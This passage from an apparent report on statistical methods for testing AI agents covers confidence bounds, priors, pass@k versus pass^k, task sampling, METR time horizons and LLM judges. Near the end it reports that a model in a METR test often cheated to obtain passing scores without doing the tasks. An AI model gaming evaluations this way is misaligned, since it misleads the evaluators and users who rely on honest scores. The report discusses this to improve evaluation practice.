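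When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 failure-free runs give a bound of 1% and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1%.

If some runs fail, the tester needs the general method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n runs, the bound is the value of p that makes the chance of k or fewer failures 5%:

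Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. For a 1% target, one failure raises the number of runs needed from 299 to 473, and two failures raise it to 628.

A simpler method assumes that the observed failure rate is normally distributed around the true one. When no run has failed, this method gives an interval of zero width, so a single successful run would seem to prove that the agent never fails. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the method because its intervals miss the true value too often when failures are very rare or very common, and uses the Clopper-Pearson bound instead.

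A small test with no failures is only weak evidence that a target is met. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) use the rule of three in *ANI-Gamut* to plan how many runs they need to test AI agents that configure computer networks. To claim that an agent has less than a 1% chance of damaging an existing service, they would need a few hundred runs for each setup. Their pilot had 20, 6 or 4 runs per setup, depending on the task, and no run caused any damage. The exact 95% upper bounds on the chance of damage are 14%, 39% and 53% respectively, so four runs without damage are consistent with an agent that causes damage half the time.

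### What each statistic costs in runs

A tester who starts with a uniform prior and sees n clean runs has an uncertainty distribution with a simple form. The probability that the failure probability is at most x is

1 − (1 − x)^(n+1)

and the mean is 1/(n + 2). To pass on its median, the agent needs this probability to be at least 50% when x is 1%. That requires 0.99^(n+1) to be at most one half, which takes 68 runs. To pass on its mean, it needs n + 2 to be at least 100, which takes 98. The 95th percentile takes 298, one fewer than the confidence bound, because the uniform prior counts for as much as one extra clean run.

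These numbers depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice when testers know little, gives more weight than the uniform prior to failure probabilities near 0 and 100%. It puts about 6% of its weight on failure probabilities below 1%, compared with 1% for the uniform prior.

| Statistic that must be at most 1% | Clean runs, uniform prior | Clean runs, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
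| Median | 68 | 23 |
| Mean | 98 | 49 |
| 95th percentile | 298 | 191 |

Both priors have a mean of 50%, and a tester could describe either one as neutral. But changing from one to the other halves the number of failure-free runs needed to pass on the mean and cuts the number needed to pass on the median by two-thirds. The 95th percentile is less sensitive to the change, but passing on it still takes 107 fewer runs. A rule that names the statistic but lets the developer choose the prior therefore lets the developer largely decide how strict the test is. A developer whose prior already had a mean of 1% could even pass a mean test without running the agent.

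### How often a good agent fails the test

An agent that succeeds on 99.5% of runs fails half as often as the target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even an agent that succeeds on 99.9% of runs has only a 74% chance. The table gives the chance of passing each of four possible tests.

| True failure probability | 68 runs, no failures | 98 runs, no failures | 299 runs, no failures | 473 runs, at most one failure |
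|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 71% | 61% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 91% | 74% | 92% |

As with the reactor simulations, the longer of the last two tests is just as strict at the target but passes good agents more often. The extra 174 runs are probably worth doing for a developer who expects a failure probability of 0.1%.

A system whose failure probability is closer to the target needs far more runs to show that it meets the target. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which sets out a way to plan tests of AI systems, considers a system whose failure probability is about half the target. For a 1% target and 95% confidence, such a system would have about an 82% chance of passing a test of about 1,940 runs that allows up to 12 failures.

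GS and colleagues calculate similar numbers for policies, which are programs that learn by trial and error to control a machine. To show with 90% confidence that it fails in at most 5% of runs, a policy needs 45 runs if it never fails, 77 if it fails once and 2,275 if it fails 100 times. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, and most of the runs are needed to distinguish that from 5%.

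GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding runs only while the results so far leave a pass possible. This is a sensible way to decide when to give up, but if the tester also stops as soon as the policy passes, a wrong pass becomes more likely. Suppose a tester checks a policy after 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs, and passes it if it has had no more than 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures respectively. Each check alone would wrongly pass a policy with a failure rate just above 5% at most 10% of the time. Together they would pass it about 20% of the time, because the policy has four chances to pass.

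The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by using a bound that stays valid whenever the test stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) takes the second approach. Such a bound has to be somewhat wider than one for a fixed number of runs, because it must hold at every possible stopping point at once.

Testing one system in several conditions creates the same problem. GS and colleagues ran each policy 10,000 times in each of nine noise settings and divided the 10% allowance for error equally among the nine. One policy failed 4.6% of its runs without noise. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, so it missed the 5% target. If this had been the only setting, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

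### When a tester can state only part of a prior

Few testers could defend every detail of a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, testers state only the part they can defend. They then find the full prior that agrees with this part and gives the worst result, and use that result.

For example, suppose the target is a failure probability of 1%, and a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent's failure probability is at most 0.5% but isn't willing to say anything more. The agent passes on its median with no runs, because the tester already believes it is at least as likely as not to meet the target.

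For the 95th percentile, the worst prior puts the favourable half of the belief at a failure rate of 0.5%, the rate in that half least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other half just above 1%, where an agent that misses the target is most likely to have a clean record. Each clean run then multiplies the odds of the favourable half by only 0.995/0.99, so the tester needs 585 clean runs to be 95% sure that the agent meets the target.

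The worst prior for the mean is different. Moving the unfavourable half of the prior to a higher failure probability raises the mean, but failure-free runs also rule out a higher value sooner. After 55 failure-free runs, the mean is highest when that half is at about 2.8%. The mean is then just below 1%, so the agent passes.

The conservative tester needs 585 failure-free runs, almost twice the 298 that the uniform prior requires, despite starting out far more optimistic about the agent. The uniform prior puts almost all its weight on agents that fail often, which a few dozen failure-free runs can rule out. The conservative tester has to allow for an agent that only just misses the target, which is the hardest kind to detect.

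This result is arguably too pessimistic, because nobody believes that an agent's failure rate must be either 0.5% or just above 1%. The tester can reduce the pessimism by specifying more of the prior, for example by limiting the probability that the rate is between 1% and 1.5%. Reviewers can then see this extra assumption. The tester still has to base the original 50% on other evidence, such as records of similar agents, because the calculation can't check it.

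### Failure probabilities too small to test

By the rule of three, showing that a failure probability is at most p takes about 3/p failure-free runs. Bracciale and colleagues consider a 1 in 100,000 chance of damage a suitable standard for agents on commercial networks. Showing that an agent meets that standard would take about 300,000 failure-free runs. Ray and Thakkar calculate that a target of one in a billion takes about three billion. If each run lasted an hour, 1,000 copies of the system running day and night would need about 340 years to complete three billion runs.

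Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) concludes that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because they would require too much testing. It also finds that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found while programmers are still correcting the software, don't remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

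According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software in systems at safety integrity level 4. But another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The same work cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on this problem.

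A Bayesian tester also needs many failure-free runs. A system that fails once in a billion runs will almost always complete 10,000 runs without failing, but a system that fails once in a million will do so 99% of the time. Observing 10,000 failure-free runs therefore raises the odds of the better system over the worse one by only about 1%. A tester who ends up confident that the failure rate is one in a billion got nearly all of that confidence from the prior.

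The uniform prior gives a rough idea of how far a clean record can support a claim about the future. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean runs, there is about an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million.

When testing can't narrow the distribution much, the choice of statistic matters more. Suppose a standard sorts systems into safety classes that each cover a factor of ten, such as 1 to 10 failures per million runs. An expert gives a lognormal distribution whose most likely value is about 3.2, the middle of that class on a logarithmic scale. If the error factor is above about 4.2, the mean is above 10, which is in the next worse class. An expert who is unsure by a factor of five could therefore name one class as the most likely while the mean is in the next one.

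### Proving most cases and testing the rest

Ray and Thakkar reduce the three billion runs by combining testing with proof. They divide a program's possible inputs into regions. For some regions, a solver (software that checks logical formulas) can prove that the program always behaves correctly. The tester then samples only from the remaining regions.

One example is a safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more. About 0.57% of the inputs it receives in use are that large. A single proof rules out failure on all the smaller inputs, so the tests can use only inputs of 50 or more, and each run is then about 176 times as informative as a run drawn from all inputs.

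If the unproved inputs make up a share w of use, and the system fails on a fraction r of them, its overall failure probability is w × r. If w is one in 1,000, a target of one in a billion requires r to be at most one in a million, which takes three million failure-free runs to show. If w is one in a million, 3,000 runs are enough.

Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures and did not test any program to one in a billion. In one of their experiments, their tool took about 520 runs to determine whether a rate of about 0.67% was above or below a threshold, however close the threshold was. Plain sampling still gave no answer after 200,000 runs when the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the rate. In another of their experiments, though, plain sampling took less effort for rates above about 1%, because proofs also take effort.

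The current tool handles only programs with whole-number inputs and fairly simple arithmetic. A large language model is far outside that range, so the method is probably more useful for the ordinary software around an agent, such as a filter that blocks dangerous commands. If the solver could prove that the filter stops a certain kind of damage whatever the agent does, nobody would need to test the agent for that damage.

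### Combining tests of separate parts

A developer can also use redundancy to claim a very small failure probability with fewer runs. Suppose 3,000 clean runs of each of two programs show that each fails at most once in 1,000 runs. If they fail independently, they fail together at most once in a million runs. But Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Showing directly that the two programs fail together at most once in a million runs would take about three million clean runs of the pair.

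*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often AI agents fail together in a trial of 18,000 missions, in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. If each of two such agents failed 10% of the time, they would fail together about 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link significantly, but using one from a different company made no significant further difference.

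These results should worry a developer who has one agent check another's work. The effect reverses when every agent has to succeed. Agents that tend to fail on the same missions also tend to succeed on the same ones, so multiplying their success probabilities underestimates the chance that they all succeed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a lower bound on a system's overall success probability that doesn't assume independence between agents. The tester measures how often each agent succeeds, and how often each pair or larger group succeeds together, then computes the lowest overall probability consistent with those measurements, allowing for sampling error. In one four-stage system, measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 25%. Adding groups of three raised it to 41%.

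They also warn against filling the gaps with a standard statistical model of how failures are correlated. In one of their examples, three agents each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The standard model puts the chance that all three succeed at 39%, but the true figure could be as low as 33%. More data of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the 39% figure even if it is wrong.

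A lower bound of 41% still doesn't help a developer who needs 99%. Running the whole system and counting its failures is much better where possible. The Clopper-Pearson bound then applies without any assumption about how the agents affect each other, but the missions must still be independent and come from the same population. Repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't meet that condition, since some tasks are harder than others.

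### Dangerous tasks with several steps

In a test of whether an agent can do something dangerous, a clean record is one with no successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record shows about a task with several steps. Success at the whole task may be too rare to observe, so testers start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step and check whether it completes that step.

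They apply their method to a 2024 test of two early Gemini models on a task with four steps. Each model tried each step ten times and failed every time. If the four steps are equally hard, each model's 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that its success probability at each step is at most 8.8%. A model with an 8.8% chance of success would fail 40 times in a row only 2.5% of the time.

The agent's chance of completing the whole task depends on what it loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of getting them from a fresh start is at most about 1 in 16,600. The record then shows that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps, or within 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and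 the same record can show that its chance of finishing is at most 1% only for up to 10 attempts.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of finishing a four-step task within a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure erases all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, they need about 16 million. A developer could therefore make an agent much easier to certify by preventing it from saving its work, if the same restriction applied in real use.

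Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent has no other route to its goal. They also assume that its chance of success at each step is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent learned the solution during training and would succeed at every step. Multiplying four success probabilities of 5% gives 1 in 160,000, but the agent's real chance of finishing is 5%. The paper also cites 2024 work by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates built from individual steps can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

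### When test runs differ from real use

Even a very long failure-free record can mislead if real use differs from the test. In one of GS and colleagues' simulations, a policy that had to reach a goal failed 2.9% of 10,000 runs under ideal conditions. That many runs measured its failure rate under those conditions precisely, and the rate was comfortably within the 5% target. But when they added a small amount of random noise to what the policy observed, it failed 39% of its runs.

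A tester who knows how use differs from the test can correct for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends sorting existing test cases into classes, then weighting the results by how often each class occurs in use. Suppose an agent completes 270 easy tasks and 30 hard ones without a failure, and half the tasks in real use are hard. After 30 clean runs, its failure probability on hard tasks could still be as high as 9.5%. Even if it never fails on easy tasks, its overall failure probability could be 4.8%, although the 300 clean runs seemed to show that it was at most 1%.

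Testers can also use importance sampling, in which they deliberately test dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then give those results less weight to compensate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that, on its benchmarks, this takes fewer samples than a bound based on simple counts.

The weights are only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of real use. If a drone crashes only in storms, and storms are ten times as common as the tester assumed, its true crash probability is ten times the estimate. Ray and Thakkar's method has the same weakness. If the unproved inputs are ten times as common in use as the tester thought, a bound of one in a billion becomes one in 100 million.

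## How should repeated runs of an AI agent be summarised, and how wide is the uncertainty?

Evaluators usually test an AI agent on a fixed set of tasks and run each task several times. The results vary because some tasks are harder than others, and because the agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. A single success rate combines these two sources of variation.

### Spread across tasks

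Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and succeeds 75% of the time on each of the other 40%. Its median success rate across tasks is 100% and its mean is 90%. Its 10th percentile, the success rate on the task a tenth of the way from hardest to easiest, is 75%. The agent therefore meets a 95% target on the median but misses it on the mean and the 10th percentile.

These figures describe how the agent's success rate differs between tasks. They don't come from an uncertainty distribution, and they would stay the same if the evaluators had unlimited data. In practice the evaluators have to estimate them from a sample, and each estimate has its own uncertainty distribution.

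The median is a lenient test of this agent, and it is harder to estimate than the mean. Suppose the evaluators draw 20 tasks at random and run each one often enough to know its success rate almost exactly. The mean success rate over the 20 tasks then has a standard error of only 2.7 percentage points. The median is 100% in about 76% of such samples, 87.5% in 12% and 75% in 13%.

The right summary depends on who uses the agent. A company that gives it a random mixture of tasks will see it fail 10% of the time, as the mean predicts. A customer who needs it for the same task every day will see it fail either never or a quarter of the time, and the mean describes neither case. A developer who wants to promise every customer a level of reliability therefore needs a low percentile of the per-task success rates.

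With too few runs per task, success rates seem to vary more between tasks than they do. If an agent had a true success rate of 90% on every task and ran each task five times, it would succeed in all five runs on about 59% of the tasks. The observed success rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, all of it due to chance. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) correct for this by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed success rates. They calculate the chance variance as the average variance of a single run within a task, divided by the number of runs per task.

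The agent's performance can also differ from one complete evaluation to the next. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a proposed standard for reporting such results, gives an invented example in which three models each attempt the same coding problems 100 times. One model looks best in a single evaluation but has the lowest average. The other two average 52.9% and 54.0%, with 95% intervals of 49.5% to 56.3% and 47.3% to 60.7%. Against a target of 49%, both would pass if judged by their means, but only the one with the lower mean would pass if judged by the bottom of its interval.

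For most measures, Ortin recommends reporting the mean, or the median when the results are clearly skewed or contain strong outliers. That may be sensible for a measure like running time, but it would be a poor rule for success rates across tasks. These are often skewed because the agent does badly on a minority of tasks, which are the ones that someone setting a reliability target should worry about.

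### Success at least once and success every time

Two common statistics describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators average these values over the tasks to score the agent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that putting the overall success rate into the formulas generally gives a different result. The agent with a 90% average illustrates the difference.

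| Runs (k) | Pass@k | Pass^k | 90% raised to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 81% |
| 8 | 99.999% | 64% | 43% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 60% | 12% |

Pass^8 is 64% because the agent succeeds every time on the easier 60% of tasks and has a 10% chance of succeeding eight times in a row on each of the others. 43% would be right only if every task had a 90% success rate. (The state-of-knowledge correlation between two identical pumps has the same mathematics.) As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, while pass@k rises towards the share on which it has any chance of success.

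After eight runs, a developer could truthfully report either 99.999% (pass@8, the chance that at least one run succeeds) or 64% (pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed) for this agent. Pass@k is a reasonable summary if someone can easily check each result and try again, as with code that comes with good tests. If each failure does harm, for example because the agent has already sent a payment to the wrong account, the user needs pass^k.

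Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both statistics from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. The unbiased estimates, with C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them, and 9 of those leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. The estimate is unbiased, even though 0.9^8 is about 43%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will sometimes succeed in all 10 runs, which gives an estimate of 100%, and sometimes in fewer than 9, and its estimates will average exactly 0.9^8. Raising each observed success rate to the eighth power instead would give an average of about 55%, because overestimating the success rate raises its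 eighth power by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The formulas also require at least k runs of each task. An evaluator with five runs per task can't estimate pass^8 without assuming something about how the success rates are distributed.

Milletarì and Kundu apply these statistics to a language model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on 507 tasks in five areas, before and after further training on business tasks. The training raised the average success rate in every area, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support and from 64% to 68% in retail. It made no statistically significant difference to pass@5 or pass@20, but pass^k rose noticeably. They conclude that the model mostly became more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. The averages don't show that the observed success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, though some of those falls must be due to chance.

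### How many tasks are behind the runs

Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent succeeds at least 85% of the time. The evaluators run 20 tasks 50 times each, and the agent succeeds in 90% of the 1,000 runs. If they treat the runs as independent, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the one-sided 95% lower bound is 88%, so the agent passes.

The trouble is that 50 runs of one task reveal a lot about that task and nothing about the tasks the evaluators didn't choose. If M is the number of tasks and N the number of runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

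between-task variance / M + average within-task variance / (M × N)

Suppose the tasks' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The between-task variance is then 0.15², or 0.0225, and the average within-task variance is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.0225, or 0.0675. With 20 tasks and 50 runs of each, the standard error is 3.5 points and the lower bound is 84%, so the agent fails the reliability test. The 1,000 runs estimate the mean success rate about as precisely as single runs of 75 different tasks would.

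| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Lower bound | Meets the 85% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 84.3% | No |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 3.4 | 84.5% | No |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 85.9% | Yes |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 87.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 88.4% | Yes |

Running the same 20 tasks ten times as often hardly moves the bound, and no number of runs of those tasks would raise it to 85%. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 40 tasks raises it to at least 85%. The simple calculation is right only in the last row, where every run is a different task.

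If the agent will only ever do these 20 tasks, the first term of the formula drops out and the lower bound is 88.6%. So whether the agent passes depends on whether the target covers only these tasks or also others like them. Most people who set a target presumably mean to include other tasks, since they want to know how the agent will do on work that isn't in the test.

Milletarì and Kundu simulate an evaluation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing the tasks' true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%. The correct standard error is 7.3 points. Treating the runs as independent gives 2.5 points, which is 2.9 times too small.

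Zhou and colleagues find a similar error in real results. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. Intervals that pooled the five runs as if they were independent were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. With correct intervals, the data could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

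Tasks can also be related to each other. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 94 tasks from seven companies, covering six kinds of work, and average scores range from 62 out of 100 for technology research to 30 for human resources. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent would do at an eighth company has a sample of only seven companies, however many tasks each one supplies. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 in one agent product and 53 in another, so a result applies only to the combination of model and software that the evaluators tested.

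The formula also assumes that the evaluators drew the tasks at random from the work the agent will do. In practice they usually choose tasks that are available, easy to score or interesting, and the interval does not account for this.

### What repetition can buy

Compared with a single run of each task, unlimited repetition can reduce the variance of the average by a factor of at most

1 + average within-task variance / between-task variance

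In the 20-task example this is 1 + 0.0675/0.0225, or 4, so repeating the runs could halve the width of the interval. Fifty runs of each task give nearly all of that reduction.

Zhou and colleagues measured this ceiling on their programming problems and found much less to gain. It ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across 14 of the models, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. The gain is small because models were usually consistent on each problem. On average, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on 80% of the problems.

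The ceiling could well be higher for agents. The models ran at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is), and each wrote a single program without using tools. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions before reaching a result has more chances to go wrong on one run and right on the next. Zhou and colleagues say themselves that the method is what carries over to other tests, because two or three runs of each task are enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling.

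If new tasks cost nothing, the evaluators should run each task once and spend everything on more tasks. But writing and checking a task can cost far more than running it. If a new task costs r times as much as a run, the number of runs per task that gives the narrowest interval for a fixed budget is

√(r × average within-task variance / between-task variance)

If a task costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is about 17 in the 20-task example and about 5 for Zhou and colleagues' problems. Zhou and colleagues also find that the exact number of runs matters little. If problems cost ten times as much as the evaluators had assumed, five runs of each would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design for the same money.

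This calculation concerns the average success rate. An evaluator who wants pass^8 still needs at least eight runs of each task.

### Small sets of tasks

The lower bounds above assume that the average success rate follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is roughly normal, but 20 tasks aren't many. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue against using intervals of this kind for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

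The danger is greatest when the agent does very well. Suppose it always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest. In 36% of random samples of 20 tasks, it will succeed on every run. The observed spread between tasks is then zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and a lower bound of 100%. The agent would pass a 99% target even though its true success rate is 95%.

Treating each task as one result avoids this. If an agent never fails on 20 tasks, the exact binomial bound on its average failure rate is 14%, whether the evaluators ran each task once or 50 times. If they wrongly treated 50 runs of each task as 1,000 independent results, the bound would be 0.3%. So unless the evaluators assume something about how success rates vary between tasks, the 299 runs without a failure that a 99% target requires must be on 299 different tasks.

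For pass-or-fail results, Ortin recommends the Wilson interval, which, unlike the usual normal interval, doesn't shrink to zero width when every run succeeds. It contains every success rate that fits the observed result, using the standard error that would apply if that rate were the true one. After 20 successes on 20 tasks, its one-sided 95% lower bound is 88%, compared with 86% for the exact method. The Wilson interval is approximate, and when the true rate is near 0 or 100%, it can miss that rate somewhat more often than the stated 5%.

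Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. It can't show the uncertainty after a perfect record, because every new sample would be perfect too. Arawjo (2026) tested many methods by simulation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

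### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, summarises an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled human would take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR pays experts to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful experts' times. (If those times are lognormal, this estimates their median.) METR then runs the agent six times on each task, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that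 the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, so it has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls.

The 50% here is a success rate that METR chose, not the median of an uncertainty distribution. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR's original set of tasks gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A cautious user might take the lower end, but that is still an estimate of the task length at which the agent fails half the time. Someone who needs the agent to succeed four times in five should start from the 27-minute horizon and then check its uncertainty.

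The two horizons give a b of about 0.58 for this model, and the curve then gives a horizon for any success rate. The horizon is about 2 minutes at 95% and about 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure shouldn't be taken seriously. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer. But the calculation does suggest that a horizon of nearly five hours implies little about a target of 99%.

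A 50% horizon also combines differences between tasks with chance variation between runs of the same task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR says it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed third, its average chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task (pass^8) would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

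The human times also add uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR treats them as exact, although some are based on very few attempts or on an estimate. Allowing for this widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would matter far more, because it would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The growth rate of horizons from one model to the next changes by less than 10% in all of these tests. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single horizon, but that doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare a single horizon with a target.

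Using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. It also means that a horizon between 2 and 30 minutes is hard to estimate precisely. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 27 minutes, but a slightly lower success rate on short tasks might have reduced it to a few minutes.

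METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the strongest models. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so most of that interval is above the range they can measure reliably.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff didn't find any of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks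 AI can complete in real research with 80% success are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's measurements suggest. An interval calculated from METR's software tasks doesn't cover this difference, because it only accounts for variation among tasks of the same kind.

### When the score itself may be wrong

So far, we have assumed that the evaluators know whether each run succeeded. METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the results can depend on this assumption. The model often cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's 50% horizon.

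| How METR scores the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The interval for the standard method doesn't contain the other two estimates because it accounts for the choice of tasks and for chance, but not for the choice of scoring rule. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

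Counting cheating as failure seems right for a reliability target, since the user doesn't get the work done. It is less clearly right for measuring the most a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, and the standard method would miss this.

Many evaluations have no automatic check and use another AI model as a judge. Suppose an agent really succeeds on 85% of runs and the target is 90%. The judge accepts all the real successes but also 40% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 91%. With 1,000 runs on different tasks, the lower bound is 89.5% and the agent narrowly fails, but with 10,000 it is 90.5% and the agent passes. More data makes the wrong verdict more likely because the interval narrows around the judge's 91% instead of the true 85%.

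This judge would look good by the usual standards. It agrees with human graders on 94% of runs, and its Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is 0.72. Researchers often call that "substantial agreement". Arawjo shows that a real judge with substantial agreement could lead a researcher to publish a false finding. When a judge gives numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist is often greatest where its agreement with humans is almost perfect.

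Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of runs that the judge has also graded, and the evaluators use the average difference between the two sets of grades to correct the judge's figure for the rest. In the example, suppose people grade 200 further runs and find that the judge wrongly accepted 12 (6%). The corrected success rate is 91% minus 6%, or 85%.

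The correction adds its own uncertainty. With 1,000 runs graded only by the judge, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points and a lower bound of about 82%. The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points and a lower bound of about 81%, so adding 1,000 grades from a fairly accurate judge raises the lower bound by only about a point. Grading 10,000 runs with the judge would hardly help further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

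As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.56. An evaluator may still be able to use a biased judge to tell which of two agents is better if the bias is the same for both. Bias is a problem when testing an agent against a fixed target, because it shifts the agent's score but not the target.

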